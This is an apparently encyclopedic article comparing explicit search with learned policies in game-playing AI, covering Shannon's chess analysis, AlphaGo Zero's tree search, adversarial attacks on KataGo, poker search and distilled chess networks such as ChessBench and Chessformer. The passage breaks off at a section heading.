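# Explicit search and learned policies in frontier AI systems

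## Choosing by search and choosing by a learned policy

An AI system often has to choose one action from many, such as a chess move, a step in a proof, or the next word of an answer. In explicit search, the system generates several options when it gets the problem, works out what each would lead to, and takes the one with the best score. With a learned policy, it runs a neural network that has already been trained to output good actions. The network uses a fixed amount of computation however hard the problem is. Many strong systems mix the two methods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a tree search with a trained network. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they try out and drop ideas there.

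In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described both methods as routes to perfect play, before any machine could use them well, and dismissed both as impractical. In the first, the machine follows every move and every reply to the end of the game, then works backward from the results. A position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, calculating the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. In the second, the machine looks up the right move for each position in a "dictionary", which would need about 10⁴³ entries. Shannon added that the entries could come from a chess master or from the exhaustive calculation, so search could fill the dictionary. Present systems approximate both methods. They stop their searches early and rely on estimates,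 and they replace the dictionary with a network that generalises from examples.

### The basic terms

The exact meaning of "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. At each step the system, or agent, observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward it collects over time. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines the policy as a function π that gives, for each state s and action a, the probability π(s, a) that the agent takes a in s. Under this definition, the function can itself run a search. People who contrast policies with search mean something narrower, a network that maps the state directly to the probabilities. This is usually called an amortized policy, because the computation used to find good answers during training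 is spread over all later uses.

A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. When the only reward is the result of a game, it amounts to the chance of winning. Shannon wrote a crude one for chess by hand, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small terms for weak pawns and the number of legal moves. AlphaZero and its successors learn their value functions from data.

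A world model predicts what follows from an action. In chess, the rules do this exactly, but a robot has no such rules for its surroundings, so it must learn a predictor or act without one. Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences. Agents that learn without an explicit world model are called "model-free", and for a long time this seemed to mean that they could not plan.

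### Two formulas

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gave the two forms of choice names that other writers on AI safety have taken up. Direct optimisation computes the best action for the one problem at hand:

a*(x) = argmax over a of U(a; x)

Here x is the situation, a ranges over the possible actions, U(a; x) scores the consequences of a under some objective, and "argmax" picks out the a with the highest score. The work starts afresh with every new x. Amortized optimisation does its work beforehand, over a large set of problems:

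θ* = argmin over θ of the average of L(π_θ(x), a*(x)) over the training problems x

For a new x, the system then plays π_θ*(x). Here θ denotes the network's adjustable parameters, and L measures how far the network's answer is from a good one. The fitting happens once. After that, the system only evaluates the fitted function, and the objective U no longer appears in the calculation.

Direct optimisation takes an argmax over scores of each option's predicted consequences. A network that plays its most probable move also takes an argmax, but over its own output probabilities, which need not depend on any prediction of where the move leads.

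*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) treats the same idea more formally and adds two distinctions. The first is between fully amortized models, which don't use the objective after training, and semi-amortized models, which do, typically to improve a learned guess over a few steps. The second is between training the network to copy solved examples, as in the formula above, and training it to produce answers that score higher on the objective. Reinforcement learning has to rely on scores of some kind, because nobody has a list of right actions to copy.

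The speed-up at run time can be very large. One of Amos's examples is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, trained on handwritten digits. Its learned component handles a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Amos reports a 25,000-fold speed-up (the rounded times give 20,000).

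There is no assurance that the network will work on problems unlike those it trained on. Amos expects full amortization to work best when solutions are predictable and the range of problems is not too wide. Millidge argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, whereas an amortized one would arrive at the best possible summary of its training data. More computation would not supply good solutions that are missing from the data. This argument seems right for a network that copies examples, but it fits less well for a policy trained on scores, since training can turn up actions that no example contained.

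Millidge did not expect pure cases to be common. Systems usually combine the two methods. A learned policy gives the planner a starting point, and a learned value function lets it avoid searching every sequence of actions to the end.

### A small example

Suppose a player has three possible moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The numbers are the player's chances of winning after each reply.

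| Move | One reply | Other reply | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A policy that has learned to favour A plays A immediately. A search that assumes the worst reply to each move compares the resulting values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and plays B. This search follows the minimax rule that Shannon proposed, which is to choose the move with the highest value after the opponent's best reply.

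The policy could prefer A even if it was trained well. If the opponent finds the stronger reply with probability p, then A is worth 0.9 − 0.7p and B is worth 0.6 − 0.1p, and the two are equal at p = 0.5. A is therefore the better move against opponents who miss the stronger reply more than half the time. A policy trained mostly against such opponents is right to prefer A when it plays them, but that preference is a mistake against a better opponent who usually finds the reply.

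Search depends on the accuracy of the six numbers, which usually come from a value function. If the value function wrongly rates the bad reply to A at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the worst case for A becomes 0.6, and the search plays A, as the policy did. Search also takes more computation, since it needed six evaluations here and the policy needed only one pass through its network. Looking five such pairs of moves ahead would take 7,776 evaluations.

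### Where search can sit

Search can happen in four places: during training only, in a program around the network at run time, in the text the model writes, or in the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer). One system may search in several of these places.

The developers of the player above could confine search to training through distillation, which means running the search on many positions, recording its choices, and training the network to reproduce them. The finished network would play B in a single pass, and an observer who saw only that network would find no search program. Reinforcement learning researchers use two related terms, which Alver and Precup (2022) contrast in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Background planning uses a model to improve the policy ahead of time, while decision-time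 planning uses it to pick the next action.

When the search is a program around the network, ordinary code calls the network many times, keeps track of the options and makes the final choice. The contribution of this kind of search is the easiest to measure, because the experimenter can switch the program off and test the network alone.

A reasoning model can search without such a program. It writes out an approach and, if that leads to a contradiction, tries another. The text it has already written serves as its memory. Before reasoning models existed, Millidge described chain-of-thought prompting as eliciting a very basic form of planning.

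Search in the activations is the hardest to detect, and Millidge thought it would be hard for a network to acquire, because a network with a fixed number of layers has no loop in which to iterate and no obvious way to branch. Later work has weakened that argument, at least for small and specialised networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the 15-layer policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the engine's external search. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not, then replaced the activations at one square of the board with those from a slightly altered position and observed how the output changed.

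The landing square of the player's second move, which is the third move of the winning line, stood out. Overwriting that square's activations in the tenth layer cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential square with no special role in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple classifier reading the activations also identified the landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a randomly initialised copy of the network.

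Jenner and colleagues showed look-ahead along one line of play but did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what search properly means. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported that Leela's policy network holds information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers more than one sequence. The effect varied a good deal from position to position. Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes learned priors overriding it in a Leela network.

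Leela therefore has search in three of the four places, all except written text. The version that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from the output of tree searches by an earlier model. The full engine runs a tree search around the network, and the network also looks ahead by itself.

Stronger evidence that a network can search internally comes from an agent that was not trained to imitate a search algorithm. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's activations which way it would later push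 a box off a given square. Across the whole board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent abandoned routes that proved infeasible. When the researchers altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The procedure resembled a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. However, this agent is recurrent and passes its state through the same layers three times before each action, so it has the loop that Millidge thought a searching network would need.

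*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows theoretically that a network without a loop can search. In its construction, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with k layers searches a graph with a look-ahead horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3), which is 9 for six layers and 129 for ten. The paper also proves that training on suitably chosen examples can produce this construction. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) identifies a search in a trained model that reasons in hidden states instead of text. The hidden state tracks which node of a graph the model can currently reach, and a circuit of eight components updates it. Both papers study artificial tasks, so they leave open how much large language models search internally on ordinary problems. But because a trained network can search internally, describing one as "without search" can safely mean only that no search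 program runs around it.

### Measuring strength

In games, researchers usually measure what search adds in Elo rating points, which are computed from a player's results. A player rated R₁ has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) against a player rated R₂. People loosely call this the chance of winning, though it counts a draw as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, a 100-point lead gives 64%, a 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

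The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, and each pool of players sets its own scale, so ratings from different pools cannot be compared directly. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's network, without external search, reaches a rating of more than 2600 on the chess site Lichess. This does not show that the network would earn a 2600 rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, which is grandmaster level.

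An idealised optimiser is a theoretical agent that considers every option, predicts the consequences of each and chooses the one that best serves a fixed objective. Shannon imagined a chess game between two such agents, who look at the pieces for a moment before one of them resigns or offers a draw. Theorists disagree about whether systems that search come closer to this ideal than trained networks do.

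That dispute depends partly on whether the gains in capability have come from more search at the moment of choice or from better policies learned beforehand. Distillation makes this harder to settle, because a network that answers in one pass may be strong because of searches run during its training.

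## Tree search guided by a neural network

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, used tree search both to choose its moves and to train the network that guided the search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started from random play and learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero uses the same search, and MuZero runs it inside a learned world model.

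A single network outputs both the policy and the value, which here ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

### One simulation

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. It starts with the current position and adds new positions one simulation at a time. For each move a from a position s, the program stores the network's probability for the move, P(s, a), called the prior. It also stores the number of visits, N(s, a), and the average value those visits returned, Q(s, a).

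A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The constant c sets how much the program explores. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. This bonus shrinks as a move collects visits, so the choice of move eventually depends mainly on Q.

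When the path reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated, the program adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once. The move probabilities become the priors of the new branches, which start with no visits and a Q of 0. The program then goes back up the path, adding a visit to each branch and including the new value in its average. It reverses the value's sign at every step because the players alternate. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played fast games from the new position to the end, which is where the "Monte Carlo" in the method's name comes from, but AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's value.

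Here is one selection step with c = 1 and 16 visits so far, which makes the square root 4.

| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits N | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The simulation goes down E, although the network initially gave D twice the probability of being right. Suppose the simulation finds a strong reply there and returns −0.9. E's average drops from 0.3 to 0.1 and its score to 0.28, so the next simulation goes to D. If E's average instead stays at 0.3, the next six simulations all go to E, which then has 11 visits to D's 10.

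After the search, the program chooses a move by visits rather than Q. It plays move a with probability proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how much its choices vary. With τ close to 0, as in matches, it always plays the most visited move. Choosing by visits is safer because a single lucky evaluation can give a barely explored move a high average, but a move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search explores it further. The drawback is that visit counts take time to reflect a change in the averages, so if the search above stopped at 16 visits, the program would play D.

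MCTS averages over the opponent's replies, but its result moves towards the minimum that Shannon's minimax rule would take. The selection formula also picks the opponent's moves, from the opponent's side, so the strongest reply gets a growing share of the visits. Move A in the earlier example, worth 0.9 after one reply and 0.2 after the other, averages 0.55 when both replies get equal visits. Once nine visits in ten go to the stronger reply, the average falls to 0.27.

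### Learning from the search

During training, AlphaGo Zero plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. From every position it saves the search's move probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network's outputs for that position are p and v. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

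l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pushes the value towards the actual result. The middle term, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The last term discourages large parameters. Its c is a separate constant, which Silver and colleagues set to 0.0001.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search returns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. Training therefore moves probability from the first move to the second. The next search from a similar position starts with better priors, so it needs fewer simulations to reach the same result and can use the rest to search further.

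Silver and colleagues let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. Their larger run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player played better within 24 hours of training.

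The loop can also amplify mistakes. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess program in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. An early version did little search in very long endgames and left those positions out of the main training data. The network then often failed to finish won games before the limit on game length, and the program labelled the unfinished games using the evaluation from a shallow search. At the worst point, 27–32% of games hit the limit and 36–38% of new training positions had these unreliable labels, which made the next network even worse at endgames. The program recovered after Braun restored full searches in the endgame and at the cut-off, but Braun also made several other changes and did not separate their effects.

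### Why researchers call the search a policy improvement operator

Policy iteration, a classic method in reinforcement learning, alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and using those estimates to build a better one. Silver and colleagues describe MCTS as a "policy improvement operator" because it takes in the network's policy p and returns a policy π that usually picks much stronger moves. Training then moves the network's policy toward π, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues found by experiment that the search usually improves play, but did not prove that it must.

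Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit counts compute. They define a target policy π̄ as the solution of

π̄ = argmax over y of [ Σ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y) ]

Here y ranges over all ways of dividing probability among the moves, and q(a) is the search's current average value for move a. The KL divergence measures how far y departs from the network's policy p, and it is zero when y equals p. The weight λ equals c√N / (|A| + N) for N simulations and |A| moves, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. As a result, π̄ starts close to p and shifts toward the moves with the highest q(a) as the number of simulations grows.

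The selection formula provably always picks the move for which an extra visit would raise this objective fastest. The chosen move's share of the visits is also provably never above its share in π̄, so each simulation adds a visit to a move that is not yet over-represented. Both results hold with one visit added to each move's count, which avoids dividing by zero.

In the example with D, E and F, the visit shares are 57.9%, 31.6% and 10.5% when the additional visits are included. Solving the equation gives π̄ values of 40.1%, 54.8% and 5.1%. Only E's visit share is below its π̄ value, and E is the move that the formula selected.

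If π̄ stayed fixed during the search, every visit share would end up within (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N) of it. For the 362 outputs of a Go network and 1,600 simulations, this bound is 0.18, which is fairly loose. In a real search, π̄ moves because q and λ change with every simulation.

The definition does ensure that the average q under π̄ is at least as high as under the network's own policy. The network's policy is one of the candidates for y and has a KL penalty of zero, so π̄ must score at least as well after its own penalty is subtracted. In the example, the average rises from 0.15 to 0.20. But q is the search's own estimate, so π̄ can still be weaker in actual play if the network misjudges the positions at the ends of the branches.

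The analysis also explains why MCTS is weak when it can run only a few simulations. Visit shares are then ratios of small whole numbers, and a newly discovered good move needs many more visits before its share reflects its value. Grill and colleagues therefore replaced the visit shares with π̄ in a scaled-down MuZero and tested it on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 simulations per move, the new version learned faster and scored clearly higher, mostly because π̄ gave the network a better training target. From about 24 simulations upward, the two versions performed comparably.

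### What search adds when the program plays

In a tournament at 5 seconds a move, the full AlphaGo Zero earned an Elo rating of 5,185. Silver and colleagues also entered its network without search, playing the move it rated most probable, and it earned 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full system. No match could measure that directly, so the estimate depends on results against players of intermediate strength.

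The network alone was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. Better networks also made the search stronger. With the search fixed at 5 seconds a move, a more modern architecture added over 600 points, and merging the separate policy and value networks added around 600 more.

The 2,130 points measure only what search contributes at run time. The network learned by imitating searches, so its 3,055 points also come partly from search. Neither figure shows how well a network could play if its developers had built it to play without search. Later chess networks provide evidence on this question.

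Braun measured the same effect in chess at several search budgets, with matches against fixed settings of the chess engine Stockfish 13.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain of 1,593 points comes from the first 100 searches, while the last 90,000 add 137 points. Parallel search may explain part of this flattening. At the two largest budgets, the program explored 4 and 16 branches at once, choosing each without the results of the others still in progress. Each match also had only 100 games, and at small budgets the rating depended noticeably on the opponent. With 100 searches, the program rated 2,328 against a different Stockfish setting.

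More searching did not make up for a weak network. Braun distilled the program into a version with 13.4 times fewer parameters. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller version had a rating of 2,873, slightly below the original's rating with 1,000 searches per move.

### Blind spots that survive the search

Errors in the network's priors or values can misdirect the search. A prior that is too low can keep the right move out of the tree. Suppose c = 1, the right move has a prior of 0.001, and the best alternative keeps a score of 0.3. The untried move has a Q of 0, so its score is 0.001 · √N, and the search first visits it only after about 90,000 simulations. Until then, the search produces no evidence for raising the prior in training. Silver and colleagues reduced this problem in self-play by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors at the root of the tree.

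An inaccurate value estimate makes the search less accurate even on branches it explores thoroughly. If the network's estimates are wrong in the same way for a whole class of positions, averaging many of them preserves the error. The search can correct it only by going deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates accurately.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has a weakness of this sort. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not inspect its parameters. It also used MCTS, with KataGo's network in place of its own on KataGo's turns in the search tree.

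The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found what became known as the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack also works without the patch:

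| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary trained to beat KataGo is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs.

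During these games KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. Its search relies on a network that wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, so most branches look favorable. More search makes KataGo's evaluation of the decisive positions more accurate, but the improvement is slow. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

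KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from cyclic positions, and later increased the share. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues recovered much of its strength by training it further against the new network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, to test whether this local processing caused the vulnerability, as KataGo's developer had suggested.

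| Defence | Attack | Less search by the defender | More search by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| The same, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | not reported | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | not reported | 42% at 65,536 |
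| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic | not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

The percentages are the attackers' win rates, and the 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time. Training KataGo on cyclic attacks largely stopped the attacks it had seen, but new attackers found other versions. The transformer, which had trained only on its own self-play games, also lost to a cyclic attack. The new attacks often took little computation. The one that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent.

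Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring of stones. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, and they put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. It was less effective than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more deeply.

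The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same strengths and misconceptions. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, few training games will show that rings are vulnerable. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has yet confirmed it by training a comparable program against more varied opponents and finding the weakness gone.

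Search made the attacks less successful in nearly every comparison. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a valid tool for robustness but will not make a program fully robust by itself.

### Hidden information

Wang and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation as one possible remedy. This method, which has beaten professional poker players, plays through a game many times and gradually raises the probability of the actions that would have done better. Poker needs such a method because the value of a position depends on the players' strategies. Suppose a pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100. If the opponent calls, they gain 200 chips if the bet was a bluff and lose 100 if it wasn't. Calling therefore gains 50 chips on average if half of such bets are bluffs, but loses 70 if a tenth are. The visible cards and bets are the same in both cases, so a value function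 like AlphaGo Zero's, which takes only the position as input, has no single correct value to learn. The bluffing rate also changes, since a player who expects a call will bluff less, so the search has to work out both players' strategies together.

Libratus, which beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, computed a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game in advance. During play, it recomputed the strategy in finer detail for the part of the game it had reached, requiring that the new strategy give the opponent no better result than the old one. Pluribus extended search to six players in 2019. It looked only a short way ahead and assumed that at the end of each line of play every player could choose among several ways of continuing, so its plan could not depend on the opponents sticking to one. ReBeL, from 2020, came closest to AlphaZero. It replaced the position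 with a "public belief state", which combines the visible cards and bets with the probability of every hand each player might hold, given the strategies in use. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this state has a definite value, so ReBeL could train a value network through self-play and search.

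## Networks trained to play without search

AlphaGo Zero's developers trained its network to guide a search, and it lost more than 2,000 rating points when it played without one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how strong a chess network can get when it is trained to play without search. They distilled the search of Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, into a transformer.

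### Distilling Stockfish

A network can learn to copy several different outputs of a search. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 61%, 60% and 5%. In behavioural cloning, the training label is only the best move, so the network learns to treat the 60% and 5% moves as equally wrong. If the labels are the values of all three moves, it also learns that the 60% move is nearly as good as the best move and that the 5% move is a blunder. Leela's networks copy the share of visits each move received in a tree search, which keeps some of this information.

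To build their dataset, ChessBench, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion action values, which are estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move, and would have taken 8,864 days without running searches in parallel. Stockfish reports its evaluation x in hundredths of a pawn, so they converted it into a winning chance:

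winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%.

The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It takes a position and one candidate move as input, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance. A short program runs the network once for every legal move, calculates the average winning chance from each set of probabilities, and plays the move with the highest average.

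Memorisation can't explain the network's performance. Ruoss and colleagues tested it on 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and a solution counted only if every move was right.

The choice of label made a large difference. A version with 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained on action values, but only 65.7% when trained on best moves. Most of this advantage seems to come from having more data, because each position supplies about 29 action values but only one best move. A comparison using equal numbers of examples largely confirmed this.

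### The gap that remains

Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. They set the rating scale by fixing the 270-million-parameter network at 2,299, its rating against other programs on Lichess.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero policy network | One pass | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero value network | Best-valued legal move | 1,992 | 82.0% |
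| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela policy network | One pass | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela value network | Best-valued legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| ChessBench network | Best-valued legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The network is rated 412 Elo points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% in games between them. The teacher, Stockfish searching each move separately, is itself 224 points weaker than Stockfish searching the whole position in about the same total time. Searching the whole position works better because results for one move let Stockfish skip parts of the search for others.

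The ChessBench network solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating over whole games is 171 points lower, so the puzzle results understate the remaining gap. One reason may be that a whole game gives the network many chances to make a mistake. Over 40 moves with 30 legal options each, it must make about 1,200 estimates. If it badly overrated one losing move in a thousand, it would blunder about once a game, because it plays whichever move it rates highest. A search would catch many of these errors by looking at the opponent's reply.

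Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would need about ten more doublings to match its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would close the gap.

### Does choosing the best legal move count as search?

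The program around Ruoss and colleagues' network lists the possible moves, scores each by its predicted outcome and takes the best. This fits the definition of explicit search, although Ruoss and colleagues say that their network plays without it. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a very similar procedure as "emulating a search of depth 1".

Whether the ChessBench player counts as searching depends partly on engineering. If a network output the values of all legal moves in one pass, a program that played the highest-valued move would look like an ordinary learned policy, even if it made exactly the same choices. Neither design examines the opponent's replies, so any information about them has to come from training. The ChessBench player is therefore best described as a search one move deep that relies almost entirely on an amortized evaluation.

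Choosing moves by value in this one-move search, instead of playing the policy's top move, added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela in the tournament, and 38 for Monroe and Chalmers's largest network. Comparing moves may not account for all of these gains, because the policy and value outputs also learn from different labels. In the table, the ChessBench network is rated about the same as Leela's policy network (2,299 and 2,292), but it runs about 30 times per move, while Leela's policy network runs once. When Leela's network also scores every legal move, it is 119 points stronger than the ChessBench network.

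### Why the same network rates 2,895 against humans

The ChessBench network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on Lichess when it played only humans, almost 600 points above its rating against programs. The human-only rating is not directly comparable with its teacher's Lichess rating of 2,713, which came from games against programs.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several explanations but have confirmed none of them. Most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups form nearly separate pools whose ratings may not match. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

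The third explanation is that the network is bad at finishing won games. Any winning chance above about 99.2% falls into its highest range, so it can rate a mate in three and a mate in five the same. It also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch between winning plans without completing either. Human opponents tend to resign in such positions, but programs play on. To reduce the problem, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both programs rate all five above 99%. The player therefore gets some help from search, but only when it is already winning easily.

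The network's play has been called grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that description because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times.

### Stronger networks since ChessBench

Some of the gap after distillation came from the network's design. The ChessBench transformer reads the board as a sequence of symbols and learns one fixed encoding for each place in the sequence. But which links between squares matter depends on where the pieces are. A long diagonal, for example, matters most when a bishop or queen can use it.

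In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) replaced this design with one that treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and adjusts the links between them to suit each position. In networks of about 4 million parameters, the adjustable links added 83 points over a fixed encoding of each square. They then trained a version with 191 million parameters to copy searches from Leela's self-play games. In their tournament, they again set the ChessBench network's rating at 2,299.

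| Network | How it chooses a move | Rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | One pass | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer | Best-valued legal move | 2,466 | 152 billion |
| ChessBench network | Best-valued legal move | 2,299 | 427 billion |
| Older Leela network | One pass | 2,096 | 12.5 billion |
| Older Leela network | Best-valued legal move | 2,168 | 249 billion |

Each rating has a margin of error of 36 to 40 points. With one pass, Chessformer is probably stronger than the ChessBench network while using about 1/56 of the computation. The two networks learned from different searches, so the new architecture may not explain all of the improvement.

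Chessformer also made the full Leela engine stronger. Monroe and colleagues played Leela with Chessformer against Leela with an older network that has about as many parameters, with 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Chessformer's advantage was 112, 111 and 105 rating points, from the shortest limit to the longest. With one pass and no search, its advantage over the same network was 278 points. Search seems to make up for much of the older network's weakness, although around half of the engine games were draws, which keeps rating differences small. Versions of Leela with other, weaker Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in the final of a major knockout event, TCEC Cup 11, and finished ahead of it in two other tournaments.

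Networks still play much worse without search than with it. Chessformer's higher rating without search is 2,466, which is 392 points below the 2,858 that Leela reached with an earlier network and 400 simulations. The two ratings come from different tournaments, so the comparison is rough.

In some positions, though, a learned evaluation is more accurate than a very large search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. Their 240-million-parameter network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish still rated its advantage at seven pawns after searching 11 billion positions, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers picked this game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

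### Training a network for its own games

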